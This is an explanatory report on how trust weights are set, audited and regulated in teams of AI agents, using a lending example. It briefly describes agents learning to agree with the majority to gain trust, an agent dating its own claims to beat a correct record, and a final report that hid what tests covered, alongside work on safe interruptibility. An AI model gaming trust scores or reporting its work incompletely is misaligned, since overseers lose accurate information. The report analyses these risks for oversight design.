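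Retraining can even strengthen the error. In the simplest example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), every applicant would repay, but the starting model refuses nine-tenths of them. The training data include repayments only from the remaining tenth, and retraining on those pushes the model as far in the wrong direction as its settings allow. The paper proposes setting upper and lower bounds on the chance that a refused applicant would have repaid, and training against a worst case within those bounds. In a simulated lending test, this came close to training with every outcome known, but it requires someone to supply credible bounds.

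Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. If the lender approves, at random, 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, it can count each of their outcomes 50 times to represent the whole group. In their accounting, a repaid loan gains 0.3 units and a default loses 0.7, so if half of 200 test loans default, the tests cost the lender 40 units, the profit on about 133 repaid loans. Random approvals may be acceptable in lending, but randomly releasing defendants to improve a bail model would be much harder to defend.

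The tests can also target overruled agents. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) studies learners that follow expert advice but see the right answer only after saying yes, just as one has to taste an apple to know whether it's good. In an easy version of the problem, one expert is never wrong and only a few recommend saying yes at a time. The learner says no until some expert has been overruled √T times, where T is the number of cases, and then starts following that expert's recommendations. If a recommendation proves wrong, the learner drops that expert for good. Over 10,000 cases, an agent would be tested after 100 of its approvals had been overruled.

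Real agents make mistakes, and a rule with no randomness then leads to more errors than a randomized one. With 10,000 cases, 10,000 experts and a best expert that errs 100 times, Chase and Mehalel's formulas give roughly 1,000 mistakes for the best deterministic learner and 400 for a randomized one, ignoring constant factors. The lender's three agents are far outside the range where the deterministic figure is known to be the best possible, but the comparison is still a reason to prefer random checks. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) runs its random checks separately for each type of action, so that common types don't crowd out rare ones.

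Disagreement between decision-makers is another source of evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person might accept an applicant whom another refuses. A lender could similarly run two sets of weights and randomly assign each application to one of them. Each set would accept some applicants the other would have refused, and the lender would see whether they repaid.

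### Trust earned by agreement

Marks based on agreement are plentiful, but they can undo a sound adjustment. Suppose a version of Gou and Liu's trust rule keeps scores across cases and marks agents only for agreeing with the majority. The operator knows that one agent is usually right when it dissents, and raises its trust from 0.3 to 0.9. If the agent agrees with the majority on 30% of cases, its score falls back below 0.5 after 11 updates, even if it was right every time.

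If agreement is measured against the weighted decision, the opposite can happen. At a weight of 0.6, the lender's credit-history agent decides every case, so it always gets the top score. An operator who raised a bad agent's weight to 0.6 would see its score stay high and might take this as confirmation that the change was right.

If the models are fixed and don't receive their scores, the rule only shifts weight to agents that already agree with the majority. If training rewards agents for high trust scores, it can teach them to agree with the majority. Either case can lead to what Reid and colleagues call false consensus, where agents reinforce a shared wrong conclusion. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) has agents take turns writing the shared reasoning, so that a minority can insert corrections before the answer is complete. This substantially improved accuracy when most agents were instructed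 to favour the same wrong answer, but it doesn't fix a trust score that rewards agreement.

### Mutual trust between people and AI

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a related feedback loop between people and an AI adviser. Each person tries to estimate the same unknown number by repeatedly taking noisy measurements and consulting the adviser, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat the adviser's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again each time they consult it.

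If there are N − 1 people, the adviser gives each of them a trust weight λ₁ and each person gives the adviser λ₂, the repeated evidence grows or shrinks on every round trip by a factor of

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

When the factor is below 1, the echoes fade and the group finds the true value. When it is above 1, they grow exponentially while genuine evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early measurement errors become permanent. In a group of 100 people, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor past 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of several settings. The group converged on the truth when the factor was 0.9, and it settled on a false value every time when the factor was 1.1. Letting trust vary doesn't prevent these permanent errors if trust changes slowly and the factor stays above 1 by some margin.

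The model suggests that an adjustment is useful only if it lasts. Suppose 20 people and an adviser have trust weights of 0.3, which makes the factor 1.8. Halving the people's trust in the adviser lowers the factor to 0.9. False confidence that grew by 80% on each round trip then shrinks by only 10%, so it takes five or six round trips to undo the growth from one earlier trip. If learning restores the old trust before then, the growth resumes.

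The other evidence is less directly about agent weights. In one simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed contested opinions with an "authority", played by the same model, that summarized their views. Over 200 rounds, the copies converged on extreme positions. The trust levels were assigned in advance, and the topics had no measurable right answer. Qiu and colleagues also analysed messages from 167,062 people using ChatGPT models. After each of three model updates, the trend in the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts turned downwards. But over the whole period, diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 Turbo ones. Among individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

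None of this work studied a learned trust weight or an operator changing one. The chat data measured the variety of people's concepts, not whether their beliefs were true or how much they trusted the model. The mathematics is relevant to agents that read one another's conclusions and mistake repeated conclusions for new evidence, but it can't show how often real teams do so.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

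*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing for those trips. Trips outside now average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage the trips. Orseau and Armstrong use this example to ask which learning algorithms are unaffected by human interruptions. They call an algorithm safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again.

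Interruptions don't bias what Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learns, because it estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually follows, even if a person forced it. If the best next action is worth 1 and a person forces an action worth 0 half the time, Q-learning uses 1 as the value of the next action, while Sarsa uses 0.5 on average. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

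The proofs for these two methods assume a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and endless opportunities to try every action. The chance that pressing the button interrupts the agent must therefore stay below 1, though it can approach 1 over time. The proofs also assume that the designer has specified the right reward. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time.

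The result applies only partly to aggregation weights. Safe interruptibility means that human intervention doesn't change what the system learns. The moving average at the start of this section already has this property when the marks don't depend on the override, because it ends up at 0.9 whatever the operator does. The property is desirable when a person stops a robot in the rain, but it may disappoint an operator who cuts trust in an agent for a good reason and wants the cut to last. Where the override hides outcomes, as with refused loans, the guarantee fails because the system can no longer try everything.

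The repair for Sarsa suggests that, after a decision override, the system should compare each agent's own recommendation with the outcome. Suppose the credit-history agent recommends refusing the loan, the operator approves it, and the applicant defaults. A system that scores agents by the final result would mark down the one agent that was right. GPTSwarm can't easily make this comparison, since it learns its links from the team's result alone. Its learning method, REINFORCE, also belongs to the policy-search family, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

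## What records does an auditor need, and what does the law require?

If a system keeps updating its weights, they may have changed by the time somebody complains about a decision. Suppose the lender's system refused an application in March with weights of 0.6 for credit history, 0.25 for income and 0.15 for debt. The applicant asks why in December, when the screen shows 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15. An auditor who applies those weights to the stored votes gets +0.1, which is an approval, and might wrongly conclude that the system broke its own rule in March, because nobody kept the weights it used then.

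### What replay requires

To check an old decision, the auditor has to replay it, which means recomputing it from the inputs, outputs and weights of the time.

| Record | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| The application as the agents received it | Whether an agent misread the facts or had the wrong facts |
| Each agent's output, with its model and prompt version | Who voted which way, and on what grounds |
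| The weights in force at that moment | Whether the votes should have led to this decision |
| The version of the code that combined the votes | How it handled ties, thresholds and missing answers |
| Every change to a weight: old value, new value, who or what made it, when and why | Whether a person or the algorithm set the weight |
| The final decision and any decision override | Whether the system or a person refused the loan |

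The lender has to save what the agents wrote at the time, because replay uses those outputs instead of asking the agents again. A language model can answer the same question differently on another day, and its vendor may have withdrawn the March version by December. The record also needs the code version, because the weights don't show what the program does when a call to a model fails, as one did in Tunctürk and colleagues' vote on hazard codes.

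If the agents talk before they vote, the lender also has to keep their messages. Even with those messages, an auditor can replay only the final vote count. No formula specifies how a trust weight written into a prompt affects the conversation, so the auditor can only read the transcript, or rerun the conversation many times and see how often it ends the same way.

The weights take up so little storage that size is not a good reason to leave them out of the records. A full set of edge weights for 20 agents is 380 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes. Saving a full set with each of 10,000 decisions would take about 30 megabytes.

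### When only today's weights survive

The auditor could use the old votes to infer a range for the old weights, but not their exact values. In March, the credit-history agent voted to refuse and outvoted the other two agents. If their weights were 0.25 and 0.15, its weight was above 0.4, but it could have been 0.41 or 0.9.

Running the learning rule backwards is hardly better. With a moving average that keeps a fraction a of the old score, the score before a mark z was

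T_old = (T_new − (1 − a)z) / a

Each step back divides any error by a. If a is 0.9 and the screen rounds scores to two decimals, the error starts at up to 0.005. It can grow to 0.04 after 20 steps and 0.97 after 50, when the old score could be almost anything between 0 and 1. This happens even if the lender has kept every mark. If an operator has since imposed a value on the score, no calculation can recover the scores from before then, because any earlier score would have led to the same present one.

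Going forwards from the starting score works much better, because an auditor who also has all the marks in order and every manual change can recompute the exact score for any day.

### A scoring rule built for replay

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a program, the Conflict Resolution Tracer, that sits between a team of agents and the memory they share. When an agent writes a claim that contradicts a stored one, the program scores both claims without consulting any language model:

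score = (R + C + T) / 3

R is recency, which starts at 1 and by default halves every 24 hours. C is the evidence's relevance multiplied by a weight for its type: 1.00 for verified user input, 0.90 for a database record, 0.75 for a document and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported statement. T is the agent's trust score in that subject. The claim with the higher score wins unless the gap is below 0.05, in which case the program keeps both claims and leaves the old one in force. The program archives losing claims instead of deleting them, and it ignores the agents' self-reported confidence.

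Suppose the lender's memory holds a day-old database record that an applicant has a permanent job, from an agent with a trust score of 0.8. Another agent, with a trust score of 0.5, now cites a letter stating that the job ends in March. If both pieces of evidence are fully relevant, the scores are

old claim: (0.5 + 0.90 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.73

new claim: (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75

The gap is too small, so the program keeps both claims. If an operator had raised the second agent's trust to 0.65, its claim would have scored 0.80 and the program would have chosen it.

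An auditor who repeats this calculation a month later must use the original time. If the auditor uses the current time, both recency terms shrink to nearly zero and the old claim scores higher, 0.57 to 0.42. The auditor also needs the original trust scores, because these change as outcomes arrive, even though the three components always count for a third each.

For systems that also learn the weights of those components, the paper proposes, but did not test, keeping the weights fixed for a period, giving each set a version number, and recording that number with each decision. At the lender, version 41 might apply throughout March while the algorithm prepared version 42. Every March decision would carry the number 41, so the auditor would look up the weights only once. An override would have to start a new version immediately, since otherwise decisions made with different weights would carry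 the same number. Longer periods make auditing easier but delay the system's use of what it has learned.

The researchers compared their program with the common practice of letting the latest write win:

| | Latest write wins | Tracer |
|---|---|---|
| **Question answering** | | |
| Conflicts decided | 89.5% | 20.6% |
| Right, of those decided | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| Right, of all cases | 34.3% | 8.7% |
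| Right answer available but wrong one chosen, of those decided | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| **Synthetic memory test** | | |
| Conflicts decided | 96.6% | 57.7% |
| Right, of those decided | 58.8% | 69.2% |
| Right, of all cases | 56.8% | 39.9% |
| Right answer available but wrong one chosen, of those decided | 23.3% | 12.7% |

The gain in accuracy on decided cases was statistically significant only in the synthetic test. A third test, on real rumours, showed a small gain that could be due to chance. The program reliably makes fewer bad overwrites but leaves many more cases open, which would suit a lender whose staff have time to resolve them. Trust scores helped in the synthetic test. When the researchers gave every source the same neutral trust, the program decided only 32.6% of cases, and the share of its decisions that were bad overwrites rose from 12.7% to 15.5%.

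When the writes arrived one at a time, every replay on all three workloads ended with an identical memory. When the same writes arrived simultaneously, the memory was identical in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on the other two. The program lost no claims, and the runs differed only in which claim had the label "active". But that label determines which claim the agents will use, so the auditor also needs a record of the order in which the program processed the writes.

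### Recording what people did

When an operator approves with a single click, the log records the operator's name but not what they checked. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* proposes a fuller record for people who correct AI-generated labels on heating and cooling equipment.

In its invented warranty case, the system must attribute a fault to either a drifting sensor or a loose damper linkage. The agents' arguments give the sensor a score of 0.907 and the linkage 0.839. A reviewer rejects an argument based on a service bulletin because the bulletin doesn't cover the unit's serial number. The reviewer also adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor did not clear the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.016, so the system attributes the fault to the linkage.

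The record contains both sets of scores, the scoring rule and its settings, and the model and prompt version behind each argument. For each human action, it also includes a sequence number, the person's identity and a reason. The rejected argument stays in the record with the score it had before the review. An auditor can then recompute the label without running any model. The lender could record a change of weight in the same form. Event 7, for example, could show that the loan manager cut the credit-history weight from 0.6 to 0.3 after a test on 12 June showed a penalty for certain postcodes.

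Most of this is still a proposal. In the working demonstration, which handles a simpler case, a second edit to an argument overwrites the first. To prevent that, the paper recommends database permissions that let people add entries but never change or delete them. The demonstration also shows why the record should contain raw scores. Two candidate labels scored 0.045 and 0.044, but the screen displayed those scores as 1.00 and 0.99, which a reviewer could easily mistake for high confidence in both.

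A reviewer's reasons need checking as much as an agent's do. The demonstration assigns a base score of 0.85 to every argument a person adds, whatever its quality. The operator may also have thought of a written reason only after seeing which weight gave the desired result. An auditor could at least see this in a log that records the time of each trial calculation.

### Keeping disagreement visible

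If the lender stores only the final answer, an auditor can't tell whether the agents voted to refuse unanimously or by two to one. The auditor would want that information when choosing which of 10,000 decisions to examine.

*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from seeing such disagreement. Three agents debated questions about long conversations, using a shared memory in which the researchers had planted false facts. Each false fact was dated 30 days after the true one, so a rule that prefers recent facts would choose the false one. Depending on the condition, the memory gave the agents either only the top-ranked fact or all the conflicting facts with their sources and trust scores.

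Answers improved from 0.116 to 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122, and the cost was about the same. These figures come from a second run. In the first, the memory searched so few facts that it found the planted contradiction in only 12 of 51 cases, and the overall gain was 0.043. The larger gain therefore estimates the improvement when the conflicting facts reach the agents.

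Khan and colleagues also tested a filter that gave each new fact a trust score and was meant to keep out false ones. Once contradictions could reach the agents, the filter made answers worse. It rejected 3 planted facts and marked 123 existing ones as out of date. The filter gave high scores to facts about familiar names, and the planted facts contained only familiar names.

The test used one language model and no human auditors, so it is only indirect evidence about what people should see. But it does point to a weakness in the tracer's formula. If agents can date their own claims, an agent that always marks its claims as current can gain up to a third of a point over an old but correct record.

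### A full log and a reviewable one

Keeping every record can leave the auditor with too much to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a visible process from an auditable one. A complete log shows every step an agent took, but a reviewer usually starts from a conclusion and wants to find the few steps that support it.

*LEDGER* records a session with a coding agent and builds a layered map of the log. The bottom layer holds the raw records of messages, commands and results. A language model groups these into units of work, such as a command with its output, and then into phases, such as inspecting data or testing code. It also adds labelled links showing, for instance, that a command produced a file, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim. The reviewer can start at the claim and follow the links down to the raw records.

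In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a software library and reported that its tests had passed. The map showed two rounds of testing. The first covered the function's main behaviour. The agent then noticed that the function mishandled missing data, fixed it and ran a new test. A reader of the final report would have seen only one successful test run, and not what each test covered.

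For the lender, the most useful link would be from the weight of 0.6 to the test results that produced it. The two could be thousands of lines apart in the log, and without a link an auditor might never connect them.

Kim, Miao and Liu present two demonstrations but do not test whether reviewers find more errors with the map. They also warn that the language model can group records wrongly or draw a false link, so the raw log must remain available. In a plain weighted vote, code could create most of the links itself, because it can record which outputs and weights it used.

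### What the records can settle

Replaying the March refusal gives a total of −0.2. The system therefore followed its rule, but the replay doesn't show why the credit-history agent had a weight of 0.6.

Suppose the log shows that weight came from a test on old loans, in which the three agents were right 84%, 66% and 60% of the time. The auditor can put those accuracies into the log-odds formula, scale the results to add up to 1, and get 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 after rounding. The auditor can also ask whether the test included enough self-employed applicants, or whether the agents shared errors that the formula ignores. If a person set the weight, the auditor has to judge whether the stored reason was a good one instead of repeating a calculation.

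The refusal could still be wrong, for example if the system applied a well-founded weight to an agent that misread the credit file. The auditor can't check the decision against repayment, because the applicant never got the loan. The table of weights won't help either, so the auditor has to compare the agents' inputs and reasons with outside evidence, such as the credit file itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

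The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that draft guidelines from the European Commission treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs influence a decision about a person. The lender's three agents, the program that counts their votes, and the weights it uses would then all be part of a single high-risk system.

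The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table gives the current dates for a credit system, along with two older sets of rules.

| Duty | Applies from | Would disclosing the weights satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic logs | 2 December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, Article 13: information for the company using the system | 2 December 2027 | No, but it could be part of the information |
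| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | 2 December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation for the person affected | 2 August 2026, on a plain reading | Not alone |
| Data protection law (GDPR), Article 15: the logic of an automated decision | Already applies | Not alone |
| Bank capital rules, Article 172: records of overrides | Already applies, to banks with approved rating models | No |

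For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, Articles 12 to 14 apply only from 2 August 2028.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so it does not explicitly require a lender to store weights. A lender whose weights keep changing would struggle to meet the article's purposes without storing them, though this is open to dispute. The Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but a borrower may default years after the decision. A lender that deletes its logs after six months could not replay the decisions behind most of the loans that default. Financial law may require banks to keep logs longer.

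Article 13 requires the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, to make it transparent enough for the company that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it properly. A bare 0.6 isn't enough, because the deployer also needs to know how the algorithm calculated the number, how accurate the system is and for which applicants it does badly. These details may be hard to obtain when the agents come from different vendors. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. To help close these gaps, the amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access.

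Under Article 14, a person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article therefore requires a way to override decisions, but it does not require a control for changing weights. Showing an overseer the weights without giving them any power to act would not comply.

*Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The weights could help explain the system's role, for instance by showing that the credit-history agent could outvote the other two. But the main element of the refusal is whatever that agent found in the applicant's file.

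It is unclear whether people can already use this right, and a court may have to decide. In the consolidated text that Holistic AI publishes as *Article 113*, the postponement covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists the general application date as unchanged. Together, these sources suggest that the right applies from 2 August 2026. But a lender could argue that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections. It could also argue that the Act exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

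The same exemption makes weight changes legally important. Under the Act, learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned the changes in advance and documented them in the system's first assessment. Ordinary updates within the documented limits should therefore not count, but adding a fourth agent or imposing a weight far outside those limits might. The lender would need the history of its weights to prove whether a change counts.

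### Explaining an automated decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The customer asked the credit agency for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

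The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The lender's weights alone don't meet that standard. The March application would have succeeded if the credit-history weight had been below 0.4, but the applicant can't act on that because the lender sets the weight. A useful explanation would be that the lender would have approved the same application if the applicant hadn't missed two payments last year.

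Replay alone can't produce such an explanation, because the lender has to remove the missed payments from the application and run the credit-history agent again, several times if its answers vary. If the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model, the lender can no longer run this test. It would be safer to run a few such variations at the time of each refusal and store the results.

Article 15 is aimed at decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In an earlier case on credit scores (2023), the Court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a clerk approve whatever the agents decide would therefore be a weak defence. The law may also change. Kowalski reports that a draft regulation amending the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

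### Overriding a credit model

Bank supervisors have dealt with overrides for much longer than AI lawmakers have. They wrote their rules for statistical models that rate borrowers, so the rules are mostly useful as a comparison for teams of language-model agents.

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation lets banks use their own rating models, with permission, to calculate how much capital they need. Under Article 172, these banks must document when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs and who may approve it. They must record each override and the person responsible. They must also analyse how the overridden loans performed, both overall and for each person who made overrides. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, banks should also set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and act when they exceed it.

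Showing a supervisor the weights would satisfy none of these requirements, because they concern what people did and how it turned out. They usefully go further than Article 12 of the AI Act by requiring someone to check afterwards whether the overrides were any good. American bank regulators similarly concluded in their 2011 guidance on model risk that if staff override a model often, or their overrides consistently improve on it, the model probably needs revising.

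Article 172 covers changes to individual ratings, but an operator who cuts the credit-history weight for every applicant is arguably changing the model itself. Banks need their supervisor's permission for material changes to an approved rating model, so a weight change that takes seconds to make could require months of paperwork. That requirement is reasonable for a change that affects ten thousand loans, although it removes much of the speed that makes weights attractive as a control.

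### Trade secrets and gaming

One of lenders' two main objections to disclosing weights is that the weights are trade secrets. A competitor could learn from them which vendors' agents performed best in tests the lender paid for, and the vendors' contracts may forbid publishing such comparisons.

This is a good reason not to publish the weights on a website, but a poor reason to withhold them from an auditor bound to confidentiality. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the Court rejected a general rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation. A company that relies on secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The authority or court can therefore examine the weights even though the applicant may never see them.

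The other objection is that people would manipulate the system. If applicants know that the credit-history agent decides every case, they can take out a small loan and repay it just to improve their record. Fraudsters gain more, because they learn that they need to deceive only one agent, whereas with weights of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15 they would have to deceive two.

Some of what lenders call gaming, such as applicants paying off their debts, is behavior they should want. The objection is strongest where an agent relies on something easy to fake, and a lender with that problem should fix the agent as well as keep the weight confidential. The lender could also reduce the risk by giving auditors the current weights at once and publishing each version only after replacing it, though this helps little if the weights barely change between versions. Individual explanations also leak information, since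 a broker who collects a few hundred of them could work out roughly what the system rewards.

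## Do people decide better when they can see and change the weights?

No study in this section had people edit the trust weights of a team of AI agents. In the closest ones, people read a statistical model's coefficients, changed its forecasts one at a time, or redrew parts of the model. In a few recent studies, people supervised AI agents but had no weights to change. These findings apply to agent weights only by analogy, and some analogies are much closer than others.

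### Seeing the numbers

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on showing people a model's weights. In them, 3,800 people online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some people saw these coefficients, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups' answers had to come from the display.

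In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of a simple two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions. The reported statistics imply an advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments, where copying it would have served people better.

People who saw the model's coefficients were also worse at correcting a large mistake. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added the same amount for every bathorom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The estimates of people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this price than those of people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

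People who saw the coefficients may have corrected the model less because the coefficients distracted them from the apartment itself. Another possible explanation is that the first two experiments asked people to guess the model's prediction before seeing it, and those who could work out its high price in advance then stuck to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the coefficients then did no harm. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the coefficients still corrected the model less, by about a third of a standard deviation. Distraction is therefore the likelier explanation.

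The fourth experiment also tested a remedy. Some people saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. On one odd apartment, the message removed the difference between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't. On the other, it left a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

A loan officer who sees the weights 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 would probably get better at predicting the system's decisions, but might get worse at noticing that the income agent has mistaken a monthly salary for a yearly one. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants were members of the public who judged about a dozen apartments, whereas a loan officer would see the same three numbers every day and might soon stop looking at them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. They didn't test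 this, but it would be easy to try.

### Changing one result at a time

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if they make bigger ones themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its results. Participants forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for accuracy. They could rely on a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

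In the first study, of 288 people, 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the second study, of 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts and about 70% when they could. The size of the permitted change made little difference, as 71% chose the model when they could move its forecasts by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could move them by only 2.

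People wanted a nearly powerless control about as much as one five times stronger, so designers of trust-weight controls can't treat an operator's satisfaction with a slider as evidence that it does anything. A slider with no effect might please the operator just as well.

The third study, with 818 people, looked at accuracy over two rounds of ten forecasts. In the second round, people chose their own method from the three on offer to them:

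| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model's forecasts, with changes of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| The model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.20 |
| The model's forecasts, with any changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People who chose different methods may have differed in other ways, but in the first round the researchers assigned the methods at random. In that round, people who had to use the model unchanged were more accurate than those who could change it freely, and people who could make only small changes were about as accurate as those who could make none. Being able to adjust the model raised accuracy mainly by making people more willing to use it. A lender whose system already decides every application automatically would gain nothing from that.

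*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of seeing how a model works with the effect of being able to change its predictions. Its 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a model whose average error was about 80 bikes. Again, people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. Seeing charts of how the model worked had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Sixty-eight people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, so some people can improve on a model they are allowed to correct.

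Professionals may know things that a model doesn't. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies whose staff revise computer-generated forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) had already described these companies for practitioners. Staff changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and at three of the companies the changes lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

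Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and at those three companies more than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. If the staff had made only the downward changes, the gain would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, especially about sales promotions.

Large changes probably worked because of the information behind them, not their size. Fildes and Goodwin point out that making a large change takes some nerve, so people tend to do it only when they have good information. Telling staff to make bigger changes would therefore backfire. Forecasters often seemed to make small changes only to show that they were doing their job. Small changes to trust weights can be just as pointless, because they often don't alter any decision in a weighted vote.

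At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The staff were often estimating how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand rather than the most likely sales. An auditor could misjudge a loan officer in the same way, by scoring a weight change on default rates when the officer made it to stop the system from penalizing certain postcodes.

These studies are good evidence about overriding individual decisions, but weaker evidence about changing weights. The companies' staff made thousands of separate changes, so the good and bad ones partly offset each other. A changed weight applies to every later application, so if the operator was too optimistic when changing it, nothing offsets the error.

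### Editing a learned model

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) studied edits that apply to every later case. Their tool, GAM Changer, works on generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the values. A user can flatten or smooth part of a curve and immediately see the effect on accuracy. A person can also read each trust weight separately and change it without retraining the model, but a trust weight describes another decision-maker rather than a fact such as age.

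In one model, built from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, probably because patients with asthma get treatment sooner and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent those patients home. After discussing the problem with a physician, the researchers set the effect of asthma to zero.

This is the best argument for letting people edit learned numbers. The pattern was real in the records, so more records of the same kind would only have confirmed it, and the edit would probably have made the results slightly worse in a test on past patients. Seeing the problem required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. A lender's staff might similarly know that borrowers with past arrears repaid well only because the collections team phoned them every month. An agent that favours such borrowers would have an excellent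 record until the calls stopped.

The team also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had dropped implausibly to the level of people some 30 years younger. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, but the edit turned two correct predictions into false alarms among the 28 patients it affected in the test sample. An operator who watches only overall accuracy would therefore miss most of an edit's effect on a small group. GAM Changer also shows accuracy for the affected group and describes who is in it, in this case mostly women.

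A physician on the team used the tool on a second model, which predicts whether children need treatment for sepsis. The physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. The team planned to adapt that model for a large hospital. Wang and colleagues leave the effect on patients to future work, so it is unknown whether the edits improved care.

They also watched seven data scientists, four of them from finance, edit a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The participants gave the editing tool the highest possible rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about how to edit the model. It gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than applicants with a little more. Five participants found this plausible, because people who have never borrowed have less experience with credit. Two of the five still raised the score. One thought other features already covered experience, and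 the other thought applicants shouldn't lose points for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

The participants disagreed even though they all had the same chart. Past loans could help settle the part of the disagreement that was about facts, but not the part about fairness. If two loan managers set different trust weights, the lender needs to find out whether they disagree about facts or fairness before it asks for more data. One participant also worried that such a tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they wanted.

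### Equal weights

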